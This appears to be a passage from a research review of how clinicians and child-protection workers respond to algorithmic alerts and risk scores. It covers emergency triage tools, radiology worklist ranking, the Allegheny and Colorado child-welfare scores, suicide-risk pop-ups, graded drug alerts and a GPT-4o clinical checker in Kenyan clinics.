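The results differed sharply between hospitals. In the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients with the alert died, compared with 8.6% of those without it, and the risk of the combined outcome was 49% higher with alerts (95% interval 12% to 98%). These hospitals contributed only 765 patients, about 13% of the total, and large differences sometimes arise by chance when a trial compares several subgroups. The recorded changes in care did not explain the higher death rate.

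The alert was almost always right about the diagnosis, but a doctor could still cause harm by choosing the wrong treatment. The right treatment for kidney injury depends on its cause, and fluids that help a dehydrated patient can be dangerous for one with heart failure. Teaching hospitals may have more specialists who can tell the two apart, although the trial didn't test this explanation.

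## What changes when staff see a risk score instead of an alert?

Every case gets a risk score, so staff can use it to lower someone's priority as well as raise it. After three American emergency departments gave nurses a suggested triage level for each patient, nurses sent far more patients to the fast track and apparently recognised more of the critically ill, though the study had no control group. In a randomised trial at a Colorado child-protection agency, children whose cases came with a score suffered slightly less harm. Workers there did not investigate high-scoring children more often, so the score seems to have helped in some way other than guiding who was investigated.

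### How a score differs from an alert

An alert shows only whether the algorithm's estimate reached a threshold, while a score shows more of the estimate itself. The Colorado tool scored each child from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal from home within two years. That risk was below 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20. An alert with its threshold at 15 would have looked the same for a child with a 14% risk as for one with a 48% risk.

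A score also appears when the worker has to make a decision anyway, so it need not interrupt anything, which avoids one cause of alert fatigue. But staff get less clear feedback about whether to trust a score. A nurse who finds a healthy patient after an alert knows that the alert was false. But about half of the children with a score of 20 stay at home even if the score is perfectly accurate, so a child staying at home doesn't show that the score was wrong.

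A low score explicitly suggests that a case can wait, whereas staff may or may not infer that from the absence of an alert. If the score is wrong, the person may wait longer than they would have without the software.

The effect may also depend on when staff see the score. People who see it before forming their own view may anchor on it, as radiologists seem to have done when they were shown wrong suggested grades for mammograms. The Colorado teams heard the whole allegation read aloud before anyone looked up the score, but emergency nurses saw the suggested level before they assigned their own. Radiology software also rearranges the reading list before a radiologist opens a scan.

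### A suggested level for every emergency patient

American triage nurses most often use the Emergency Severity Index, a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5. It relies heavily on intuition, according to ACEP Now's *data driven approach yields new approach for emergency department triage* (2023). Vital signs are the only objective data it uses. The choice between levels 3, 4 and 5 depends on how many resources the patient will probably need. Patients at levels 1 and 2 see a doctor quickly, and those at levels 4 and 5 can often go to a fast track for simple treatment. Patients at level 3 typically wait longer.

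Taylor and colleagues studied a tool that suggests one of these levels, as *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025) reports. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, explain how it works. From the patient's age, sex, means of arrival, vital signs, main complaint and existing medical problems, the tool estimates the probability of three outcomes:

- critical care, meaning death in hospital or admission to intensive care
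- emergency surgery
- admission to hospital

The tool suggests level 1 or 2 if the patient's probability of needing critical care or emergency surgery is high enough. For other patients, it suggests 3, 4 or 5 based on the probability of admission. The suggestion appears within seconds, with a short written explanation. The nurse records whether they agree and then assigns a level, which can differ from the suggested one.

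Three departments in one health system introduced the tool at different times between May 2021 and April 2023. This table compares the levels that nurses assigned in the 180 days before and after. (The figures for levels 1 and 2 follow from the others.)

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 and 2 | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
| Level 3 | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
| Levels 4 and 5 | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |
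| All visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |

Nurses also gave high priority (level 1 or 2) to a larger share of the patients who turned out to need critical care, even though they assigned those levels to almost exactly as many patients as before. If they had only become more cautious, that number should have risen. Provided the patients were similar in both periods, this suggests that nurses had become better at distinguishing critically ill patients from others.

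Patients' median stay in the departments also fell, from 311 minutes to 292. After adjusting for other differences, Taylor and colleagues attributed 15.6 minutes of the fall to the tool. According to *What if AI ran ER triage?*, high-priority patients who needed critical care reached it more than two hours sooner.

These departments introduced the tool during the pandemic and the recovery from it, so other changes could explain part of the improvement. Visits rose by about 9%. Levin and colleagues attribute the increase to faster flow, which made room for more patients, but people may also have returned to hospitals they had been avoiding. If the additional patients mostly had minor problems, the share of patients at levels 4 and 5 would have risen and the median stay would have fallen even without the tool.

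That can't easily explain the whole change in triage levels. Nurses assigned levels 4 and 5 to 12,366 more patients than before, but the total number of patients rose by only 7,840. Even if every additional patient had a minor problem, nurses must have assigned levels 4 and 5 to about 4,500 patients who would previously have been at level 3, unless the mix of other patients also changed.

Some of those decisions could be risky. For example, chest pain became more common among low-priority patients, and shortness of breath among high-priority ones. Most chest pain isn't a heart attack, so the first change may be sensible, but Taylor and colleagues did not follow patients after they left the emergency department and could not tell whether better triage improved their health.

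Nurses who agreed with the tool more often performed better than the tool alone, and those who agreed less often performed worse than it. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the nurses who agreed more may just have had better clinical judgement. Good nurses would agree with a good tool more often even if they never looked at it, because both would usually be right, so the result doesn't show that nurses should agree more. Suppose a tool is right about 80% of patients in a yes-or-no decision. A nurse who is independently right about 90% will agree with it 74% of the time, and a nurse who is independently right about 60% will agree 56% of the time.

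Hospitals may adopt such tools for financial reasons before anyone has shown that patients benefit. Levin and colleagues estimate that the three departments' operating margin rose by $12.6 million over the period if most costs are fixed, but by $0.9 million if each visit costs the same as before. Some of them work for Danaher, a medical-technology company. Both estimates count the additional visits, which the tool may not have caused.

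### Many accuracy studies, few studies of decisions

Ashour and El-Banna (2026) reviewed 27 studies of triage by AI or telehealth at a patient's first contact with care. Across four studies of adult emergency patients, the pooled area under the curve for predicting critical care or deterioration was 0.874 (95% interval 0.845 to 0.898). In four studies that compared AI-assisted models directly with another method, the AI's area under the curve was 0.065 to 0.120 higher. These figures measure how well models rank patients but don't measure what nurses do with the ranking.

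The review's figures for missed cases are also projections, not counts of hospital patients. Under the reviewers' assumptions, AI-assisted triage would miss 12 to 38 fewer critically ill patients per 10,000 visits and wrongly raise the priority of 45 to 120 others. The benefit may well outweigh the harm, but Ashour and El-Banna conclude that the accuracy results do not establish better patient outcomes or readiness for routine use.

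*Artificial intelligence in emergency department triage* (Kim, Nam and Lee, 2025) found eight studies published between 2014 and 2024 that reported effects on workload, safety or triage performance.

### Moving urgent scans up the reading list

Radiology software can change how soon a doctor sees a scan without suggesting what the doctor should conclude. At the hospital studied in *The impact on clinical outcomes after 1 year of implementation*, radiologists read scans in order of arrival until the hospital introduced software that looks for bleeding in the brain. They then received a notification of each suspected bleed and read scans by urgency, so the system combined an alert with a ranking.

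Some departments have reported large time savings. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a 2026 review, reports that one department reduced its median time to detect a brain bleed from 512 minutes to 19. The review also reports that software that looks for clots in the brain's large arteries was associated with notifying the stroke team 22 minutes sooner after the scan and starting clot removal 23 minutes sooner after the patient arrived. The time saved early apparently was not lost later.

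Other results are smaller. Ginat (2021), in *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist*, looked back at 8,723 head scans from Chicago, 1,829 of them flagged by the software. Radiologists did not open flagged emergency scans significantly sooner than unflagged ones, so the shorter delay in the paper's title must come from other patients. Emergency scans were probably already near the top of the list. Moving up a scan that would otherwise wait more than eight hours, like those in the 512-minute example, can save much more time.

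*Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Radiology* summarises a study by Davis and colleagues in which reports took 59 minutes with the software instead of 67, and patients' stays fell from 471 minutes to 425. A report that arrives 8 minutes sooner is unlikely to shorten a stay by 46 minutes, so other changes probably contributed.

Reordering a list doesn't make radiologists read faster. If one patient's scan moves up, others must wait longer, possibly including patients whose bleeding the software missed. Suppose 20 scans are waiting, two of them show bleeds, and a radiologist reads one every five minutes. If the radiologist reads them in order of arrival, a scan waits 47.5 minutes on average. Now suppose the software flags four scans, one with a bleed and three without, and the radiologist reads those first.

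| | Average wait in order of arrival | Average wait with flagged scans first |
|---|---|---|
| Bleed that the software flagged | 47.5 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| Bleed that the software missed | 47.5 minutes | 57.5 minutes |

The flagged patient's scan is read 40 minutes sooner and the missed patient's 10 minutes later. This would usually be worthwhile, but the delay grows if new flagged scans keep arriving and overtaking the missed one. In *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020) simulated a university hospital's workflow and warn that missed cases can wait dangerously long when software sorts them to the end of the list. They also tested a way to prevent this. A simple safeguard would be a maximum wait, after which any scan moves to the front regardless of its score.

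The average reading time for flagged scans would not show this problem, so a hospital needs to measure how long all patients with bleeds wait, including those whose scans the software ranked low.

### When the Allegheny tool displayed wrong scores

Allegheny County began showing hotline workers its risk score in August 2016. A technical fault then caused the system to calculate some scores from false zeros instead of the recorded values, for instance about a family's earlier contact with child protection. Most displayed scores were still correct or close, but some were far too low or too high.

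De-Arteaga and colleagues used this accident to see whether workers followed wrong scores. They recalculated the scores the tool should have displayed and compared them with what workers did on 11,802 referrals between January 2015 and December 2017. They left out families already under investigation and calls that the law required the county to investigate.

The tool changed which referrals workers investigated, though the overall share they investigated stayed at about 45%. Among cases whose correct score met the threshold for a "mandatory" investigation, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

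Workers did not always follow the score, however. They investigated 66% of the cases that the screen labelled mandatory, and 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake, although closing a mandatory case required a supervisor's approval. They were better at correcting scores that were too low. Among cases displayed with a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. When a case should have been mandatory, they were about as likely to investigate it even if the displayed score was more than 12 points too low.

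Investigators' later decisions suggest that workers had good reason to act on the cases that were scored too low. Among the families they visited with displayed scores of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose score should have been higher, compared with 15% of the others.

These results are better than the experiments on automation bias would suggest. De-Arteaga and colleagues showed that workers resisted wrong labels more than right ones, but not that wrong labels had no effect. Workers investigated 57% of the wrongly labelled cases, and nobody knows what share they would have investigated without the label. If it were 45%, the wrong labels would still have caused many unnecessary visits.

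The recalculated scores may also include information that workers did not have at the time of the call. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that some records, such as the name of the alleged perpetrator, changed as cases developed. An investigation could itself add facts that raised the recalculated score, which could make the original score look like an underestimate. The researchers think such changes mattered less than the database fault. This is plausible, but they could not rerun the faulty system to check.

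The fault's errors were also unusually easy to notice, because the correct history was still in the county's records and workers could look it up. If a model instead gave too little weight to some warning sign, nothing in the records would contradict the score.

### Did workers make racial disparities larger or smaller?

A tool trained on past decisions can repeat any bias in them, and workers who override it selectively can add their own. De-Arteaga and colleagues found little sign that selective overrides added bias. Once they had the tool, workers investigated slightly fewer Black children and slightly more white children than before. Among high-risk cases, investigation rates rose for both groups, slightly more for white children.

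Later work on the Allegheny data found that workers' decisions showed substantially smaller racial disparities than decisions based on the score alone would have. Grimon and Mills cite two evaluations of the tool, by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince and by Rittenhouse and colleagues, in which disparities fell after workers got it. The effects on children's welfare were less clear. Both evaluations used methods with the same weakness as a before-and-after comparison.

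A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean decisions are more accurate. Workers could narrow it by recognising families whose long records reflect surveillance more than danger, or by missing some children at real risk. To tell these apart, researchers need an outcome that the agency's decisions don't produce, such as injuries recorded by hospitals.

### A randomised score in Colorado

Grimon and Mills measured outcomes by linking child-protection records to hospital visits across Colorado. Their trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children. A computer randomly assigned each household to have its score available to the teams or not, and the assignment stayed the same if someone reported the household again during the trial.

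The score summarised the family's history and left out the new allegation. Teams recorded the score in at least 73% of the discussions where it was available. They knew what kinds of information went into it but received no explanation of why a particular score was high or low.

The table shows hospital visits from 30 days after a child entered the trial.

| Hospital visits per child | Score hidden | Change with score available | P value |
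|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority | 0.543 | −13% | .112 |
| With an injury | 0.166 | −21% | .068 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 0.137 | −12% | .335 |
| Related to drugs or alcohol | 0.079 | −44% | .063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | .142 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | .585 |

All six measures fell, but no single change was statistically significant. Grimon and Mills combined them into one index of harm, which was 0.05 standard deviations lower when the score was available (P = .046). For comparison, children placed in foster care during the trial had an index 0.46 standard deviations higher than the rest.

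Showing teams the score did not change the total number of investigations or the share of high-scoring children investigated. But among children with the same score, teams that could see it chose different ones to investigate. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when teams had the score, compared with 6% when they didn't. Children whom teams decided not to investigate also suffered less harm later when teams had the score (a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, just short of statistical significance). A study that measured only compliance, or how closely decisions followed the score, would have found no effect.

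Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved teams from piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what was new. There is some support for this in the discussion notes, where teams with the score more often used words about timing, such as "new" and "prior" (an increase of 4.3 percentage points, P = .039). They also mentioned siblings and custody more often, though that increase could be due to chance (P = .059). Almost all of the reduction in harm was among more complicated cases, such as those with uncertainty recorded in the notes. The trial can't rule out that seeing any score, whatever the number, also reminded teams to consider family history.

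The size of the effect is a reason for caution. About 2,340 children were in the group with the score, so a 21% reduction means roughly 80 fewer hospital visits for injury. Teams initially sent investigators to only about 700 of those children, many of whom they would have chosen without the score, so each redirected investigation would have had to prevent a surprising number of injuries. The effect may be real but smaller, which is well within the 95% interval for injuries, from a reduction of about 43% to a slight increase.

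The results have also changed between versions. Grimon and Mills reported a 29% reduction in injuries in the January 2025 version and a 21% reduction in the February 2026 version. Earlier drafts reported a highly significant reduction in health disparities between groups of children, but that result depended on an error in how Grimon and Mills had used a statistical command. They also removed from the analysis 544 children whose cases went to overflow meetings that did not use the tool. The main significant result is for an index that combines six hospital measures, and they had specified the measures in advance but not the index.

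For 11% of the children assigned to have a score, teams tried to look it up but the system was temporarily unavailable. These children had outcomes similar to those of the group without scores, which is evidence that the score itself made the difference.

Without the score, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a low-scoring Black child than another low-scoring child, but with it, the rates were similar. The trial included only 170 Black children, though, and some subgroups in this comparison had as few as 23.

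*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a second randomised evaluation, in which supervisors in Northampton County saw a score for some of 4,752 referrals. Supervisors with the score arranged more services and foster-care placements for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. They seem to have used the score more directly than the Colorado teams did. Reports of further maltreatment fell, and racial disparities did not widen. Fewer new reports may mean that children were safer, but Grimon and Mills warn that reports are an unreliable measure of harm because they depend on who sees the child. A move to foster care also changes who sees the child.

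### What staff knew that the software did not

| Setting | Information the software used | What staff could add |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency triage | Vital signs, complaint, medical problems | How the patient looks and answers questions |
| Radiology list | The scan | Why the doctor ordered it and how ill the patient is |
| Allegheny | County records, sometimes read wrongly | The call and the correct records |
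| Colorado | Past child-protection records | The new allegation and the team's discussion |

Child-protection workers had the most to add, because the Colorado score left out the allegation they had to assess. They seem to have used this information well. Estimates by Grimon and Mills suggest that teams with discretion did better than they would have if the score alone had chosen whom to investigate, or if the county had required an investigation above a certain score. These are calculations rather than trial results, because the law did not allow the county to let an algorithm decide, but they count against a stricter version of Allegheny's "mandatory" label.

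Emergency nurses may have less to add to a model that already uses the patient's vital signs and complaint. At six Mount Sinai emergency departments in New York, nurses predicted at triage whether each of 46,912 patients would need admission, and researchers compared their predictions with a model's. Nurses were right 81.6% of the time and the model 85.4%, according to epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025). Combining the two did not improve on the model. (Neither figure is as impressive as it sounds. The nurses' sensitivity and specificity imply that about a fifth of patients needed admission, so someone who predicted that everyone would go home would have been right about 80% of the time.)

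Admission is fairly predictable, though, and a yes-or-no prediction can't convey everything a nurse has noticed. Some nurses in Taylor and colleagues' study were better than the tool alone at recognising patients who needed urgent care, so they may have known when to disagree with it.

When software ranks radiology scans for reading, what staff know has little influence on the order unless someone intervenes. A radiologist can't notice that the software missed a bleed until they open the scan. A bedside doctor who sees the patient getting worse can phone and ask for the scan to be read first, so it helps if staff can override the ranking in the reading list.

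The Allegheny workers had also learned to assess families before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that this experience helped the workers recognise wrong scores, and question whether later recruits would do as well. They are also not sure that showing the inputs behind a score would help. Workers might have spotted the false zeros sooner, or they might have trusted the summary and stopped opening the original records, which held the correct history.

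## Which changes to an alert make staff act on it correctly?

Clinicians respond to a pop-up far more often than to an on-screen warning that doesn't interrupt them. But a change that makes staff respond more to every alert also makes them act on more false ones, and few studies have measured whether a redesigned alert helps people tell true alerts from false ones. Having remote nurses check alerts first looks promising, though the evidence doesn't come from randomised trials. In one experiment, hiding doubtful advice prevented some errors, but clinicians still missed more treatments than they did without software. In Kenyan clinics, colour-coded warnings from a language model improved clinicians' notes and treatment plans, but a randomised trial found no clear benefit to patients.

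### Pop-ups and passive prompts

A passive warning helps only if staff look at the right part of the screen in time. An interruptive alert makes sure they look, but it takes some of their attention every time it appears, including when it is wrong.

*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) compared the two designs at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, in neurology clinics that did not routinely ask every patient about suicide. When a patient checked in, a model used their medical record to estimate the risk of a suicide attempt in the next 30 days. If the estimate was 2% or higher, as it was for 8% of visits, the software showed the clinician one of two warnings, chosen at random. One was a pop-up, and the other was the phrase "elevated suicide risk score" in the panel that summarises the patient's details.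 Moving the mouse over the phrase opened the same pop-up.

| | Pop-up (289 visits) | Passive prompt (307 visits) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician chose to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Notes contained an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

The odds that clinicians chose to assess a patient were almost 18 times as high with the pop-up as with the passive prompt (95% interval 6 to 49). But clinicians recorded that choice in the prompt itself, and they had to find the passive prompt first. Reviewers also found no assessment in the notes for 58 of the 121 visits where clinicians chose one after a pop-up. The second row is therefore a better guide to what clinicians did.

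Even the second row may overstate the difference. A year earlier, with no prompt, clinicians had documented an assessment for 8% of comparable visits, and the passive prompt, a discreet line of text, is unlikely to have halved that rate. The trial seems to have counted only assessments that followed an answer to the prompt, so it would have missed clinicians who asked about suicide without answering it. If the true rate with the passive prompt was about 8%, the pop-up raised it nearly threefold instead of sixfold.

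Walsh and colleagues had too few patients to measure an effect on suicide attempts or deaths. They found no recorded attempts, suicidal thoughts or psychiatric admissions in either group in the 30 days after a visit. The model's estimates averaged about 3.4%, which implies around 19 attempts among the 561 patients. The hospital's records may have missed some attempts, but the gap is so large that the model probably overestimated the risk in these clinics. Walsh, Johnson and colleagues had earlier tested the model on about 78,000 patients in *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model* (2021). They warned that its accuracy varied between settings and that hospitals should recalibrate it before using it in a new one.

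The trial also used pop-ups sparingly. Its 71 clinicians saw 289 in six months, an average of about four each. The 42% response might not last if every department added its own pop-up.

A prompt should help most where the usual process would otherwise end. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* describes an example from mental health care at three American health systems. Clinicians there normally start with a questionnaire, and may not assess suicide risk further if the patient refuses it or denies suicidal thoughts. The planned trial will add a risk model to this process.

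### Fewer alerts and graded alerts

Many hospitals grade drug-safety alerts by severity and interrupt prescribers only for the more serious ones. This reduces the number of interruptions and should raise the share worth answering.

*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports how often a three-grade system intercepted prescriptions at a specialist hospital.

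| Grade | Alerts | Prescriptions intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

The grades covered different problems, so the table doesn't show that changing an alert's grade alone would change how prescribers respond. Turning off the reminders would have removed 42% of all alerts but only about 1% of the interceptions. However, if the hospital had wrongly classed a serious problem as a reminder, prescribers would almost certainly have ignored it.

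Paterno and colleagues compared drug interaction alerts at two hospitals, using data from 2004. According to *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)*, prescribers accepted 100% of the most severe alerts in the hospital that graded alerts by severity and 34% in the one that didn't. A rate of exactly 100% suggests that the software may not have let prescribers refuse. In that case, the figure is little help in judging whether grading improves prescribers' decisions. Preventing refusal is reasonable for drug combinations that are never safe, but it would be dangerous for an alert that is often wrong.

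Labelling an alert as severe isn't enough to make prescribers heed it. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers in a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about interactions classed as "very severe". Most of these overrides were probably sensible, since pharmacists who reviewed some of them recommended a change in only 3.2%. One pair of blood-thinning drugs caused half of the alerts. The software also checked for interactions over too long a period, so it presumably warned about some patients who had stopped one drug before starting the other. Shortening that period would remove these false alerts and keep the alerts for patients who were really taking both drugs, whereas raising a threshold removes true alerts as well as false ones.

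Grading also requires someone to decide what counts as severe. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* found no agreement on the number of grades or what to call them. The American veterans' health service used two grades, and other experts suggested five. The companies that supply the interaction lists have to grade each interaction for a typical patient, because they don't know how ill a particular patient is or whether a safer drug would work.

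None of these studies counted the patients harmed because a hospital raised a threshold or suppressed a repeated alert. How much harm these changes do depends on which cases staff would find without the alert. In the earlier comparison of Model A and Model B, staff would have missed half of the patients whose true alerts disappeared at the higher threshold.

Suppressing repeat alerts carries a different risk, because a patient's condition can change after someone dismisses the first one. In the Saudi sepsis trial, a physician who answered that a patient did not have sepsis silenced the alert for 12 hours. If the patient developed sepsis three hours later, no new pop-up would appear for another nine hours. A system could allow an earlier repeat if the patient's measurements became clearly worse. Staff would then avoid most duplicates and still be warned of a real change.

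### Having someone else check the alert first

In the hospital with the "very severe" drug alerts, prescribers followed about 12% of the software's warnings but accepted 79% of the recommendations that pharmacists made after reviewing overrides. The pharmacists had already discarded the warnings that didn't matter, so a message from them was much more likely to deserve a response.

Kaiser Permanente, an American health-care organisation that runs its own hospitals, used the same principle for patients at risk of sudden decline. A model calculated each ward patient's risk from the electronic record. When the risk rose above a threshold, a nurse working remotely reviewed the record and passed the findings to the hospital's rapid response team, according to HealthDay (2020). The ward nurses did not have to sort through the model's false alerts.

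*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared patients who reached the alert threshold where the programme was running with patients who reached it without the programme. After adjustment, the risk of death within 30 days of reaching the threshold was 16% lower with the programme (relative risk 0.84, 95% interval 0.78 to 0.90). Hospitals did not join the programme at random, so other improvements in care could explain part of the difference. Because the comparison patients had no alerts, the study also can't show how much of the benefit came from the remote nurses and how much would have occurred if the alerts had gone directly to the wards.

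Such a review could cut the 114 alerts a day in the ward example to 40, if the remote nurses passed on 15 of the 16 true alerts and 25 of the 98 false ones.

| | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 16 | 15 |
| False alerts | 98 | 25 |
| PPV | 14% | 38% |

The ward now receives 40 alerts instead of 114, and more than a third of the 40 are true. Remote nurses still have to review all 114, which at ten minutes each takes 19 hours a day for every 1,000 patients. One deteriorating patient also gets no response because a remote nurse judged the alert to be false.

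Remote nurses employed to review alerts may be less likely than ward nurses to tire of false ones, because they have time to check them. In the chemical-plant experiments, students kept checking alarms that were usually false as long as they had time, and began to ignore them when they had too many other tasks. However, a remote nurse sees only what is in the record, which is mostly what the model has already used, so the nurse and the model will both miss a patient who looks grey and frightened but has normal measurements.

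Other hospitals have sent alerts to the rapid response team without a remote review, as in the evaluation of the Epic Deterioration Index. *A model-based cost-utility analysis of an automated notification system for deteriorating patients* explains the reasoning. In most hospitals, help arrives only if one of the bedside staff calls for it, so one person's oversight can prevent a response, whereas reliable industrial systems have a second route in case the first fails.

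Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, tested an electronic system that sent abnormal vital signs from two ward areas of a British hospital directly to the rapid response team. After the system was introduced, notifications rose from 405 among 2,139 patients to 524 among 2,263, and deaths fell from 173 (8.1% of patients) to 147 (6.5%). At the old death rate, about 183 patients would have died in the second period. If the system caused the whole improvement, it prevented 36 deaths with only 119 additional notifications, which is hard to believe from a before-and-after comparison alone.

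### Withholding doubtful advice

Selective prediction is meant to keep wrong advice from misleading clinicians. The software shows an answer only when it is likely to be right, and otherwise displays a message telling the user to decide alone. Researchers usually estimate the benefit by assuming that people who see this message decide as they would with no software.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians who look after hospital patients. The clinicians read real cases of acute respiratory failure and decided which of three treatments to give: antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for chronic lung disease. A patient could have any combination of the three conditions, or none. The clinicians assessed the first three cases without AI, then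 saw a model's score for each condition in the next six. One group saw every score, including the wrong ones, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of each wrong score.

The table covers only the conditions for which the researchers had identified the model's prediction as potentially harmful, nearly always because it was wrong.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
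|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatment given (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatment not given (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong predictions led clinicians to give more unneeded treatment and miss more needed treatment. Withholding those predictions brought unneeded treatment back to about the level without AI, but missed treatment remained as common as when clinicians saw them. Overall accuracy was still seven percentage points lower than without AI, though that difference could be due to chance. The rise in missed treatment from 31% to 42% was statistically significant.

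The most likely explanation is that clinicians took a withheld score as a sign that the condition was absent. If the screen shows a high score for pneumonia and no score for heart failure, the clinician has a diagnosis that explains the patient's breathlessness and sees nothing to suggest another. Jabbour and colleagues add that conditions with a score may come to mind more easily, so clinicians may think them more likely. A patient with both illnesses would then get antibiotics but no diuretics.

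Telling clinicians what the message meant did not prevent the problem. Everyone in the group with withheld predictions had to tick a statement that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and that they should make their own assessment before they could continue, but people can tick such a box and soon forget it. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used decision-support software in their practice and by 2 points among those who had. Experience with the software may help, but the clinicians who had it were also older and more often physicians, and the study was too small to test the difference.

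In the experiment, the researchers knew the correct diagnoses, which favored selective prediction because they could withhold every wrong prediction while hiding few correct ones. A hospital's software must estimate which of its predictions are wrong, so it will show some wrong advice and withhold some that would have helped.

Triage software can create the same problem unintentionally. If a missing blood test prevents a ward system from calculating a score, a nurse may see the blank and treat the patient as low risk. Hospitals could require a full unaided assessment whenever there is no score, but Jabbour and colleagues did not test this, and it would add work that the software was meant to save.

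### Colour-coded warnings in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised internship, and who must often decide without a senior colleague. Penda's software, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officer's work during the visit. Each time the officer finishes an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the model rates it:

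- green, for no concerns, which appears as a tick
- yellow, for moderate concerns, which appears as a bell that the officer can open or ignore
- red, for a possible danger, which appears as a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge

Each rating comes with a reason and a suggested action, and the officer remains free to reject it.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes several failures Penda had before it arrived at this design. In an earlier version, officers had to press a button for advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. When Penda tested the new version, closing a red pop-up could trigger another check, and another red pop-up, while the officer was still typing. The model also gave too many red ratings for incomplete patient histories, so Penda relaxed the standard. Before the designers added the green tick,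 officers waited in case a warning was about to appear.

Korom and colleagues then compared officers with and without the warnings, and a randomised trial followed a few days later. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports the trial's results. Both studies assigned individual officers at random, so officers in the same clinic could be in different groups.

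| | Earlier study | Trial |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2025 | January to April | April to July |
| Size | Almost 40,000 visits, 5,666 of them rated by physicians | 9,347 patients in 16 clinics |
| Encouragement to use the tool | Coaching, feedback and rankings from March | No added incentives or enforcement |
| Main outcome | Errors found in the records | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Result with the tool | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors | 2.2% against 2.0% without it, not a significant difference |

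Treatment failure meant that a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned hospital or emergency care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI Consult, but after adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower (95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). The adjustment matters because the two groups' patients were spread unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, officers with the tool saw 1,088 of the trial's patients and officers without it saw 401, while at another they saw 90 and 585 respectively.

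Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure. They estimate that the tool's true effect is between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. About 20 in 1,000 patients had a failure without the tool, so 13 fewer would be a substantial benefit, but the trial can't establish that the tool had any benefit.

The two studies' findings are more alike than their headline results suggest. Like the earlier study, the trial found better records with AI Consult. An expert panel reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the treatment plan were 71% higher with the tool. The earlier study, like the trial, found no clear benefit in patients' reported health. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose officers had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others (P = .23). Many illnesses in primary care get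 better whatever the clinician does, so fewer errors may change few outcomes within two weeks.

Some of the improvement may also come from fuller notes rather than better care. In the earlier study, physicians judged care from the officers' notes, and officers with the tool wrote longer ones. The largest reduction, 32%, was in history-taking errors. In the notes, an officer who asked a question but didn't record the answer would look the same as one who never asked.

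The trial's control group may also have learned from the tool. The trial began in the same clinics four days after the earlier study ended, so some officers working without AI Consult had probably already used it for weeks. In the earlier study, the share of visits in which the first rating was red fell from 45% to 35% among officers who saw the ratings, which suggests that they had begun to avoid problems before the software flagged them. If officers in the control group kept that habit, the trial would underestimate the benefit of introducing the tool to officers who had never used it.

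### How often officers heeded the red warnings

In the trial, the panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Officers followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the officer's decision about the advice justified in only 28.4% of cases. By that standard, the problem was mostly that officers gave good advice too little weight, even though they had to acknowledge each warning and could read the reason for it.

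Korom and colleagues instead counted visits that were "left in red", meaning that at least one final rating was still red. Officers in the group without warnings, where the software ran in silent mode, left about 40% of visits in red. Officers who saw the warnings did little better at first, but by the end of the study their rate had fallen to 20%.

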